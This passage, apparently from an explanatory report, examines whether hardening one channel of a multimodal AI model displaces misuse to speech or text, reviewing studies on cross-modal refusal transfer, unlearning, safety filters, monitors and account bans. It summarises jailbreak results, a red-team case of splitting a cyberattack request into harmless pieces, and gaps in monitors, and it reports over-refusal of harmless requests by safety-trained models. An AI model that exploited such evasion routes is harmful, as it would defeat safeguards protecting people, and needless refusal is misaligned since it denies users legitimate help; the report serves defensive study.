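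Theft risk fell by 48% for cars protected by Lojack, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, which offset 18% of the reduction. The increase was concentrated in the nearest states. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks the buyers wanted parts for particular models, which would explain why thieves went to another state for the same model instead of taking a different one nearby.

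The 18% figure is uncertain. His 2008 working paper, which used a longer period and a different statistical model, concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states. The 2013 estimate also leaves out models that never had Lojack. Thefts of these models in the four states fell by an estimated 298 a year (standard error 236), but the data are also consistent with an increase larger than the 119 thefts prevented.

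The comparison still supports the idea that hidden protection spreads benefits and visible protection is more likely to displace crime. Some evidence from within Mexico also supports this. Owners there had to pay for the tracking service after the first year, and only 60% did. Thieves could not see who had paid, and theft risk was still 44% lower in the second year, compared with 51% lower in the first.

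### How multimodal AI compares

Switching channels within an assistant is much easier than any switch in these studies. A fraudster whose photographed request fails can type it or read it aloud in seconds, without leaving the app. The resulting phishing email is just as useful whichever channel produced it, whereas a bicycle is a poor substitute for a motorcycle. Moving to another company's assistant may require a new account, and running a downloaded model requires suitable hardware and some skill. These points follow from how the products work, but any estimate of how many misusers would think of trying another channel is an assumption.

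Protection is also easier to see in AI systems than in cars. A car thief can learn whether a car has a hidden tracker only by stealing it and risking arrest, but a fraudster can test the speech channel by making a request. Some people who are refused a picture might think the company has improved its protection everywhere, as with the cassettes in the library, but anyone who tries speech will quickly discover the mistake. Publicly shared jailbreaks also reveal weak channels, much as Ford's advertising revealed which models to avoid. Diffusion that depends on people overestimating what is protected is therefore likely to be weaker and shorter-lived for AI than for hidden trackers, except among people who never try again. This is an inference from how the products work, without data on what users believe.

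Know-how spreads more easily as well. Ife and colleagues describe a cybercrime economy where criminals regularly trade services and malware distribution has grown from the work of a few skilled people into a large business. Once somebody has found a way to misuse the speech channel, others can copy it, so the learning cost $s_j$ falls for everyone. The trade in criminal services is well documented, but this does not show that misusers share methods for switching between modalities. They also risk losing a jailbreak if they share it publicly, because the company can read it and block it.

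Automation also makes switching easier. A program could send the same request through every channel and keep whichever answer is useful. For a misuser who makes thousands of requests, even a lot of time spent learning to use a new channel adds little to the effort per request. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* warns that AI agents, systems that act on their own, may enable persistent large-scale crime without human oversight. This warning is about the future and doesn't estimate how much misuse is automated now.

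The risk of detection could deter AI misuse either less or more than it deters car theft. A car thief faces prison, while someone who makes a harmful request to an assistant may lose only an account, which is a weak reason to stop. But a company can record every attempt. If it reviewed a random 2% of requests, it would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of a persistent misuser's 100 requests, but only a 4% chance of seeing at least one of a casual misuser's two. Such reviews would be the closest counterpart to hidden trackers, provided that the reviewers recognised misuse and a banned user could not open another account. The AI Security Institute has begun analysing anonymised usage data for signs of misuse, but it expects AI-enabled crime to become harder to detect.

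Motive is probably the most important condition and one of the hardest to measure. In the media reports that Marchal and Xu collected, most misusers wanted to influence public opinion, commit fraud or make money. People with these aims may well persist, and they have alternatives outside AI. Marchal and Xu cite anecdotal evidence that traditional ways of manipulating content were still more common. Misusers relied on easy consumer tools, which suggests that some of them would not go to much trouble after a refusal. But the reports mostly describe misuse that worked and leave out people who gave up after a refusal, so they cannot be used to estimate how many there are.

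The comparison with crime could therefore point to either displacement or a fall in misuse. Displacement is more likely because switching from pictures to text or speech takes seconds, has few consequences if it fails and produces the same result. But if many misusers are casual and stop at the first refusal, misuse will fall however easy it is to switch. Both can happen at once, because a few people may make most of the requests and switch even when casual misusers stop.

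Take the assistant that received 1,000 harmful requests a month as pictures and 100 as speech, with 440 successes in total. Suppose 90 casual misusers sent two picture requests each and ten persistent ones sent 82 each. The company hardens the image channel, all the casual misusers stop, and the persistent ones switch to speech, where 40% of requests still succeed. Although 90% of the picture misusers have stopped, 82% of the picture requests have moved to speech, so total successes fall only 16%, to 368. If instead the ten persistent misusers had stopped and the 90 casual ones had switched, successes would have fallen 75%, to 112.

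## Does hardening one channel protect the others in the same model?

The calculations so far assumed that hardening the image channel leaves the success rate for speech at 40%. That assumption holds for an image filter, but training the shared core could also lower or raise the rate for speech. Suppose again that the rate for images drops from 40% to 5% and that 600 of the 1,000 monthly image requests move to speech.

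| Outcome | Success rate for speech | Total successes (440 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection spreads | Falls to 15% | 125 |
| Protection stays put | Remains 40% | 300 |
| Protection comes at the expense of speech | Rises to 60% | 440 |

The range from 125 to 440 is almost as wide as the range between no switching and complete switching with speech at 40% (90 to 440). Some experiments on multimodal models have found that protection spreads to other channels, while others have found that it stays in the hardened one. The evidence for the third outcome comes mostly from older work on image classifiers.

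### Why protection might spread

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, studied omni-models, which learn from text, speech and other inputs together. Each layer of the core turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation. Later layers work from this representation, so if a typed request and its spoken version have nearly the same one, those layers should respond to both in much the same way. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this precise.

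The theorem measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Pick a spoken request at random and ask how many times likelier its representation is among spoken requests than among typed ones. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{speech}}}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{speech}}(z)}{P_{\text{text}}(z)}\right]$$

Here $z$ is a representation, and $P_{\text{speech}}$ and $P_{\text{text}}$ are the distributions of representations for spoken and typed requests with the same content. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. A value of 0.22 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.25, and 3.33 to about 28.

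Now take any behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. If $D$ is at most $\delta$, then

$$\left|\Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{speech}) - \Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{text})\right| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

To prove this, let $f(z)$ be the chance that the core shows the behaviour given the representation $z$. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, its averages over the two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. This distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality.

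To estimate $D$, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell spoken representations from typed ones. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. They did this for three published jailbreak methods, which they tried both as text and read aloud by a speech synthesiser. They also scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing the harmful content was. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B:

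| Jailbreak method | Estimated divergence | Largest possible gap | Score typed | Score spoken | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No information | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

For ReNeLLM the formula gives 1.29, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound says something only when the divergence is below 2. The other two gaps are within their bounds, though only just in the case of PAP. (The bound applies to these scores as well as to probabilities, because an average score between 0 and 1 fits the same proof.)

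On a second model, InteractiveOmni, the estimates for the three methods ranged from 3.13 to 3.40, so the bound gives no information. The actual gaps were much larger than on the first model, from 0.47 to 0.61. That fits the idea that poorly matched representations let the channels behave differently. But a high divergence doesn't always mean a large gap, since ReNeLLM's gap on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was about the same as AutoDAN-Turbo's.

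The worked bounds are estimates and are not guaranteed to hold. Chen and colleagues compressed each representation to 15 numbers before training the classifier, to keep the estimates stable. Compression can reduce the divergence between two distributions but cannot increase it, so the true divergence may be larger than 0.02 or 0.22.

### What the bound covers

The bound limits the gap in both directions, so it applies to protection as well as weaknesses. Chen and colleagues emphasise weaknesses, which is why their title includes the word "curse". Across five models, PAP averaged 0.82 when typed and 0.70 when spoken, while the best method designed specifically for speech averaged 0.62.

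An appendix states the same result for defences. If typed requests succeed 5% of the time and the divergence is 0.02, the spoken versions succeed at most 15% of the time. With a divergence of 0.22, the limit is 38%. Even when the two channels match well, spoken requests could therefore succeed several times as often as typed ones. In practice the gap can be much smaller. Plain harmful requests without any jailbreak had an average score of 0.04 when typed and 0.05 when spoken. However, the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 10% for typed requests to 26% for spoken ones, so the models refused spoken requests less often even though their answers were hardly more harmful.

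Some systems transcribe speech and pass only the transcript to the core. The divergence is then zero, and any protection for typed requests also covers spoken ones, apart from transcription errors.

The bound compares two channels in one version of a model, but hardening produces a new version. Training on typed requests might change how the core represents them and increase the divergence between the two channels, so a developer would have to estimate it again afterwards. The bound assumes that the spoken and typed requests have the same content, and Chen and colleagues note that it leaves out attacks on the sound itself. It also doesn't cover a filter in front of one channel, because such a filter doesn't change the core.

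### A refusal signal that pictures often fail to trigger

Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that the channels share some of the mechanism for refusing. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) gave models harmful and harmless typed requests and calculated the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it refused and when it complied. They then showed the models pictures and, whenever a picture moved the activity in that direction, pushed it further.

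Without the push, the five models refused to describe between 0.2% and 22.9% of unsafe pictures. With it, they refused between 43.3% and 78.5%. The method also raised refusals on video, from 28.8% to 88.2% on Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% on InternVL 3.5. D'Incà and colleagues took the signal from text, without using harmful pictures or videos, so it must mean something similar for other inputs.

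This is good evidence of a shared signal, but it also suggests that protection doesn't spread by itself. D'Incà and colleagues note that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from text training, and these models refused few unsafe pictures until the signal was amplified. They also found that all kinds of pictures, including harmless ones, pushed the models' activity towards refusal. They corrected for this by subtracting the average activity for randomly coloured images. Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures. Even with it, Qwen3.5's accuracy on a standard test of multimodal knowledge fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

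*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Openly harmful text reliably triggered the computation that leads to refusal, while risky combinations of picture and text often did not. Adding the signal from text made the models more likely to refuse those combinations.

*MMAligner* (2026) reports that refusals by four open models fell by 31.61% on average when the same harmful request came with an image, and two older models refused less than 5% of the time. Two other models judged that the paired prompts had the same intent in 97% to 99% of cases, so a capable model could understand the requests with images. However, these judges were stronger than some of the models that failed to refuse, so the weaker models may still have misunderstood the picture.

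The gap seems smaller for speech, at least in recent models. According to *VoxSafeBench* (2026), refusal of harmful requests carries over from text to speech with little loss, and Gemini models refused spoken requests more often than typed ones. Protection of private information carried over much less well. But in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), most models refused less and gave more unsafe answers when the request was spoken. The most striking example was SALMONN 7B, whose answers without a refusal rose by 67.14% while its unsafe answers rose by only 4.47%. Part of the disagreement between the papers may therefore come from counting missing refusals instead of harmful answers.

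All of these results compare levels of protection between channels. A model that refuses 90% of harmful text and 30% of harmful pictures might have refused no harmful pictures before its text training, in which case that training also substantially improved protection against harmful pictures. To test whether protection spreads, researchers have to harden one channel and test the other before and after.

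### Hardening text and testing pictures

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, did this with unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove an ability that a model already has. They minimised a loss with three parts:

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{keep}}$$

The first part makes the harmful answers in the training data less likely, and the second makes a stock refusal more likely in their place. The third penalises the model for answering harmless requests differently from before, again using KL divergence. Chakraborty and colleagues changed only the core, not the image encoder or the connector.

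Training two versions of the open model LLaVA on harmful text, without any pictures, lowered attack success rates on two tests that combine pictures and text. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one test and from 37.5% to 1.8% on the other. For LLaVA-1.6, it fell from 54.9% to 2.1% and from 40.7% to 1.6%. These figures rely on Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success also gave rates below 8% in all cases after training. The models answered questions about ordinary pictures about as accurately as before.

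Text training was also faster, taking 2.2 hours on LLaVA-1.5 against 14.7 hours for unlearning with pictures. Training with pictures gave worse results even on the picture tests, where Llama Guard still classified 28.5% and 21.0% of attempts as successful. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with pictures has no added benefit. But they acknowledge that their picture data covered a narrower range of harmful content than the text, so the difference may be due more to coverage than to modality.

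Their results also include an early test of whether protection spreads from pictures to text. Before any of this training, LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 48.4% of harmful typed requests. Unlearning on the narrow set of pictures reduced this to 31.6%, ordinary safety training on a broader set of pictures to 24.4%, and unlearning on text to 3.6%. Training on pictures therefore gave some protection against harmful typed requests, but less than unlearning on text did.

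### Testing both directions

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three models with the same loss. The models connect pictures to the core in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 converts each picture into a sequence that sits beside the text, InstructBLIP first compresses it into 32 items, and IDEFICS feeds picture information into the core at many layers. The table shows success rates in the channel that the training did not use.

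| Model and measure | Trained on text, tested on pictures | Trained on pictures, tested on text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no refusal phrase | 85.6% → 0.9% | 73.6% → 40.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard | 33.8% → 0.4% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP, no refusal phrase | 96.6% → 4.4% | 95.2% → 3.1% |
| InstructBLIP, Llama Guard | 12.4% → 0.0% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS, no refusal phrase | 92.6% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 31.9% |
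| IDEFICS, Llama Guard | 0.3% → 0.0% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

The paper's summary gives 0.4% for text to pictures and 13.9% for pictures to text. Both are Llama Guard figures for LLaVA-1.5, the model with the largest remaining gap. They come from different tests, one of 500 pictures and one of 72 typed requests, so 13.9% is only ten answers. But the starting rates were similar, and the rate fell much further in one direction (99%) than in the other (61%). If speech behaved as text did here, the assistant's speech rate would fall by 61%, from 40% to about 15%, the figure in the first row of the opening table.

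Neither measure is reliable. Three people labelled a sample of answers without knowing where they came from. Judged against their labels, Llama Guard missed 49% of the unsafe answers, and 74% of the unsafe answers from models that had gone through unlearning. Counting refusal phrases also missed some unsafe answers, and 31% of the answers it flagged were not unsafe, often because the model had only repeated the question or rambled. The true rates probably lie between the two measures. Unlearning did make the models safer overall, by 36 percentage points according to the labels.

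Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their designs, arguing that LLaVA's loose connection lets the core treat pictures and text separately, while InstructBLIP's narrow one forces them together. This is plausible, but a repeat of the experiment in the same paper makes it less convincing. With what appears to be the same set-up, IDEFICS failed to refuse 31.9% of typed requests in the first run and 4.2% in the repeat, while LLaVA's result hardly changed (40.3% and 44.4%). With differences this large between runs, three models are too few to show which design spreads protection best.

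Which part of the model is trained has a clearer effect. Balaji and colleagues also trained only the image encoder, or only the connector between encoder and core, on harmful pictures. In IDEFICS, training the connector cut the success rate of attacks through pictures from 76.5% to 3.5% but left the rate through text at 100%. This is the clearest example of protection that doesn't extend to another channel, and it is expected because a typed request doesn't need the parts that handle pictures. Only training that included the core reduced misuse through text.

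### Pictures of words

Balaji and colleagues then tested the models trained on text on 90 new pictures showing words. LLaVA gave answers without a refusal phrase 69.2% of the time, InstructBLIP 57.7% and IDEFICS 64.4%. Llama Guard classified 16.3%, 19.2% and 39.4% of the answers as unsafe, respectively. Balaji and colleagues describe the first set of figures as the share of suppressed behaviour that attackers can recover, which overstates what the test found. An answer without a refusal phrase may be harmless, and the paper gives no results on these pictures from before the unlearning, so the test can't show how much of the behaviour came back.

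Even so, much of the protection that seemed to have spread from text to pictures may have covered only pictures of one style. The 500 pictures in the earlier test also showed words, and there the same models almost always refused. LLaVA went from 0.9% on those pictures to 69.2% on the second set, which was deliberately more varied, without any change to the model.

To improve the transfer, Balaji and colleagues developed a method called CrossInf. It divides the core into blocks, each of which is one component of one layer, and estimates how strongly training a block on one channel would affect the other. The estimate requires a small sample of harmful requests in the second channel (50 in their measurements), but the method doesn't train on them. It then applies unlearning only to the highest-scoring blocks, 50% of them for LLaVA and 30% for the other two models. Scoring the blocks adds between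 3.8% and 8.7% to the training time.

The method works very well when Llama Guard judges which attacks succeed. After training on pictures, the success rate of text attacks fell from 13.9% to 1.4% on LLaVA and to zero on the other two models, and the success rate of attacks using the new pictures of words fell to zero on all three. When success is measured by counting refusal phrases instead, the success rate of text attacks rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1% on LLaVA and from 3.1% to 5.9% on InstructBLIP.

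For pictures of words, the paper highlights drops in attack success to 47.1%, 13.5% and 3.8%, measured by searching for refusal phrases, but each figure uses the share of blocks that did best on that test. With the shares that Balaji and colleagues chose for their other experiments, the figures are 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%, so InstructBLIP did slightly worse with CrossInf than without it. They explain that LLaVA often declines in unusual words or repeats itself, which the search counts as a successful attack, and their examples support this. But Llama Guard missed most of the unsafe answers after unlearning, so its scores of zero are weak evidence that no harmful answers remain.

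All three models date from 2023 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared with 560 billion in LongCat-Flash-Omni. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, and models trained on several kinds of input from the start, may behave differently. If newer models represent the same request more similarly across channels, the theorem suggests there would be more transfer in both directions, but nobody has shown this by hardening one channel of a leading model and testing the others.

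### Does the direction matter?

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) studies the unlearning of facts rather than of harmful behaviour. It finds that unlearning with pictures and text together carried over to text-only questions better than unlearning with text alone carried over to questions with pictures. One reason may be that the combined training data already included text. With every method, forgetting was weaker in the other channel than in the one used for training. These results suggest that developers cannot concentrate on text and assume that protection will always spread better from text to pictures.

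*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests another possible explanation, that unlearning spreads best from the channel in which the model learned the fact. When a model had learned facts from pictures and the researchers made it unlearn them through written descriptions, it mostly lost the ability to answer from descriptions and still recognised the pictures. When they used pictures for both steps, the two abilities declined about equally. A language model presumably learns most of what it knows about fraud or weapons from text, which would explain why unlearning on text worked so well for Chakraborty and Balaji, though neither group tested this.

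Damage to a model's safety also spreads only partly between channels. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), researchers trained a model on harmful data with pictures. A judge scored its misbehaviour at 70.7 on questions with pictures and 41.2 on text-only questions. A developer who checked only the text channel would have found a problem but underestimated it.

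### Protection at another channel's expense

The best evidence that one kind of protection can weaken another comes from image classifiers, which label pictures. Attackers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering the picture slightly, and developers can train the classifier to resist a particular kind of alteration. Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one classifier can resist several kinds at once in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019).

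They first proved that in some cases it cannot. In their example, a classifier guesses a label $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label most of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is mostly noise but has an average of $\eta y$, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$. Added together, the weak features also reveal the label.

One attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$. That is enough to turn the average of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, but with many features $\eta$ is tiny and the strong feature barely moves. The other attacker may make changes that add up to at most 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$. Cancelling out the weak features would take a total change of about $\alpha\sqrt{d}$, far more than 2 when $d$ is large. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the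 first attacker and fails against the second, and one that relies on the weak features does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can resist both attackers. Averaged over the two attacks, its error rate is at least 50%, no better than always guessing the same label.

Results on real pictures are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an ordinary classifier labelled none of the pictures correctly under either small changes to every pixel or concentrated changes. Training against small changes to every pixel raised accuracy under that attack to 71.0%, and the reported averages imply about 19% under the concentrated attack. Training against concentrated changes gave 66.2% under that attack and 53.4% under the other. Protection spread both ways, though unevenly. But training against small rotations and shifts left accuracy at zero under small changes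 to every pixel.

A classifier trained against both pixel attacks showed the trade-off. It was right 61.1% of the time when the attacker could choose the more effective attack for each picture, compared with the 66.2% it could have reached without any trade-off. Across the experiments, classifiers trained to resist several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than a classifier that specialised in one. On handwritten digits, a classifier trained against three kinds of attack at once was only about 50% accurate.

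Tramèr and Boneh report two error rates, which reflect different assumptions about displacement. The average over attacks fits attackers who are spread evenly over the methods and never switch, while the worst case for each picture fits attackers who switch to whichever method works. The gap between the two rates depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same inputs, as *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) later set out formally. Suppose picture attacks and speech attacks each succeed for 40% of harmful requests. Someone who tries both will succeed 40% of the time if these are the same requests, and 80% of the time if they do not overlap.

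Attackers can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh tested small pixel changes and small rotations on images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one method and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. A model that is safe with pictures alone and with text alone may similarly fail when a request uses both.

Later researchers have reduced the trade-off without removing it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines several attacks within each training step, and notes that some of Tramèr and Boneh's accuracy figures might have been lower if they had restarted their attacks more often. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) lists several other methods, including one that adapts an existing classifier to save computing time. *S2O* (2026) reports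 the best accuracy so far against three kinds of attack together, at two levels of attack strength. But accuracy against all three cannot exceed accuracy against the most damaging one, so further gains have to come from better defense against that attack.

There is less reason to expect this kind of conflict between the channels of a multimodal model. The conflict arises when features that help against one attack can be exploited by another. But a model that refuses a request because of its meaning can do so whether the request is typed, spoken or photographed. None of the multimodal experiments described here clearly made one channel safer at another's expense. The nearest case is InstructBLIP, where training only the connector on harmful pictures raised the attack success rate for typed requests, as judged by Llama Guard, from 15.3% to 27.8%. The rate for pictures also rose, from 26.9%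 to 38.0%, so the training seems to have failed rather than moved the weakness elsewhere.

In multimodal models, hardening one channel more often hurts people with harmless requests. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) examines a model after safety training on pictures. The model rejected 17.6% of a set of harmless instructions when they came as text alone, 32.6% with a suitable harmless picture, and 42.2% with a blank white one. A blank picture adds nothing harmful, so the model had partly learned to refuse because a picture was present. This makes the image channel look safer in tests but gives no protection when the same harmful request comes as speech.

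## Which safeguards cover every channel, and how even is protection in deployed models?

Besides refusal training, a developer can filter uploaded pictures or recordings, apply a text filter to a transcript, filter the model's answer, and limit the user's account. Safeguards that act early tend to protect one channel, while later ones usually cover all of them because by then it matters less how the request arrived.

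### Filters on one input channel

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes the safeguards on an image generator that accepts both text and pictures. Before the generator produces an image, text classifiers can block a written request. Image classifiers check any picture the user uploads.

Each of these filters checks only its own channel, so even together they can miss harm that arises from combining inputs. A fraudster might upload a screenshot of a bank's genuine email and type "write another one like this, with my link". The screenshot contains nothing harmful, and the typed request could be about a newsletter.

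One filter could check all the channels together. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes two such models, built on small versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, that classify text, pictures, video and audio. The tests covered each channel alone and text paired with each of the other three, but not a picture combined with speech. A filter that covers every channel can still be more accurate on some than on others, so a developer would have to test it on each.

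All filters make mistakes, and harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the assistant receives a million harmless pictures a month along with the 1,000 harmful ones, and the new image filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless pictures. That is 5,000 mistakes a month, or five for every harmful picture. Most people can type their request instead, as the fraudster can. But a blind person who photographs letters to have them read aloud cannot, and someone who finds typing painful may have no good substitute for speech. Hardening a single channel therefore does the most harm to people who depend on it, even if the error rate is the same for everyone.

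### Converting speech and pictures to text

A company can also transcribe speech, extract the words from pictures, or have a model describe what a picture shows, and then run a single text filter on the result. Any improvement to that filter helps on every channel. This approach also lets the company use classifiers made for text, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI evaluated on classifying text under several policies at once in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

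How well this works depends on what the core receives. If only the filter reads the transcript and the core still gets the original recording, the core may respond to something the transcript left out, such as a sarcastic tone or a second voice. If the core receives only the transcript, the filter reads everything the core does, but users can't get help with anything the transcript omits. For example, a student who photographs a geometry problem needs the model to see the diagram.

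Converting pictures and speech to text is quite accurate under good conditions. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turned 972 harmful requests into pictures, videos and speech, and used recognition software to check that the words had survived. Before any corrections, the software recovered the exact words from 97.8% of the pictures of text and 98.4% of the spoken requests. When background noise was added to the speech, this fell to 95.2%. The voices were computer-generated, so errors are probably more common for people with a strong accent or a speech impairment, who would then have more harmless requests misunderstood or blocked.

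Pan and colleagues also tested ECSO, a method based on image-to-text conversion that activates when it detects a harmful answer, on MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model that was unusually unsafe to begin with. The attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 33.5% for pictures of words and from 49.8% to 35.7% for speech, with almost no loss on a test of general ability. The rate for typed requests stayed at 15.6%. ECSO therefore narrowed the gap between channels, but attacks using pictures still succeeded about twice as often as typed ones.

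### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the shared core, so it can partly protect channels that the training did not use. To measure this effect, Pan and colleagues trained copies of MiniCPM-o 2.6 on four published safety datasets, two with text only and two that pair pictures with text. The table shows attack success rates. In every column except the first, some typed text accompanied the picture or speech.

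| Safety training | Typed | Picture of words | Speech | Picture and speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text only (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Text only (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| Pictures and text (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| Pictures and text (SPA-VL) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

All four training sets reduced attack success on every channel. Even with the better of the two text sets, attacks through pictures succeeded about seven times as often as typed ones. The sets with pictures protected against typed attacks at least as well and gave much more protection on the other channels, including speech, which none of the training used. Hardening this model's image channel with VLGuard would have cut speech misuse by about two thirds, assuming the number of attempts stayed the same.

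Chakraborty and colleagues got better results from text than from pictures, but the narrow range of harms in their pictures may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues converted the text and picture data into each of the forms they tested, and training on the matching form gave only slightly better results than training on the original data. This is some evidence that content matters as well as modality.

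The weakest result in the lower half of the table is for pictures and speech together, where at least a fifth of requests still succeeded. These were harmful requests without any jailbreak, so a determined misuser would probably succeed more often. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to the many ways inputs can be combined, which are hard to cover fully in a training set.

Training on HH-Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and VLGuard lowered the model's score on the general ability test by about one percentage point, and training on SPA-VL lowered it by about two. The test does not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. The experiment with the blank white picture showed that safety training can make a model more likely to refuse a request just because it includes a picture, which would again most affect people who need to use pictures.

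### Filters on the answer

A filter on the answer can catch harmful content whichever channel the request came through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* shows how much can depend on such a filter. In tests with sexual content, one version of the generator, Sunburst, produced an unsafe image about 90% of the time, and the safeguards let through 0.5%. In tests about self-harm, the generator produced unsafe images only 23% of the time, but 1.1% got through.

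The number of answers a filter blocks depends on what the earlier safeguards let through, so it does not show how good the filter is. In tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the generation layer blocked 22% of cases for the basic model and 6.7% for the version that reasons before it draws. OpenAI explains that the reasoning version often turned a harmful request into a harmless picture, which left less to block. For the same reason, OpenAI counts the harmful cases caught by at least one layer instead of adding the layers' totals. If a prompt filter catches 70 of 100 harmful cases and an image filter catches 80, together they may catch anywhere from 80 to 100.

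Text models can have similar protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's own account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes monitors that check both prompts and answers. A fast classifier looks for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes it to a slower model, which decides whether the answer breaks the rules and can block it. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers check the core's internal activity as it generates the answer. If they find a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has judged it.

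Since every channel feeds the core, classifiers that monitor the core's activity could in principle cover all of them. But D'Incà and colleagues found that pictures often trigger the core's refusal signal only weakly, so a classifier trained mostly on typed requests might miss some pictures. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. The classifiers also cover only some subjects, so stopping a request for fake product reviews would depend on other safeguards. If a model answers aloud, a text filter needs a transcript of the answer.

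Someone can also get around an answer filter by asking for pieces that are harmless on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable and never succeeded with Fable alone. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, without revealing the overall aim. In four of those sessions, they obtained an attack with the help of a weaker model that was less likely to refuse the dangerous parts. Filters on more channels would not have prevented this, because each of Fable's answers was acceptable on its own.

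Answer filters affect users more evenly than filters on a single input channel, because they block the same answers whether people type or speak. But they can refuse more harmless requests overall. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

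Safeguards can block much more legitimate work for security professionals. When OpenAI gave Astra defensive tasks that required a small demonstration attack to prove that a flaw was real, the model completed 2.4% of them under ordinary access and 92% under a programme for vetted users. To keep a wide safety margin, Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. Vetting reduces this problem, but only for people who can prove who they are and what they do.

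### Account limits and bans

Account measures apply to the user rather than to a single request. A fraudster banned for uploading harmful photographs can't use the same account to try speech instead, so bans are the only safeguard on the list that directly prevents switching between channels.

When OpenAI's monitors flag an account for biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk, the company says it may watch the account more closely, make the model refuse more of that user's requests, restrict access to certain capabilities or, in the most serious cases, suspend or ban the account. A developer can therefore make every channel harder to misuse for a few suspicious people without changing everyone else's access. In the earlier inequality, this lowers the chance of success $p_j$ on all of the company's routes at once.

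A banned person can still open another account or go to another company. Thresholds also vary between OpenAI's products. When someone uses the model through another business's app, OpenAI sees the business as its customer. It lets such businesses attach an identifier for each end user so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. If a business does not do this, OpenAI has to choose between a response that is too weak and one that punishes many innocent people.

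A mistaken ban is also worse than a mistaken refusal, because someone who relies on the assistant to read post, describe surroundings or transcribe speech loses all of these, possibly because of a single misunderstood conversation. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool that may flag valuable defensive work.

### Pictures and text in eight commercial models

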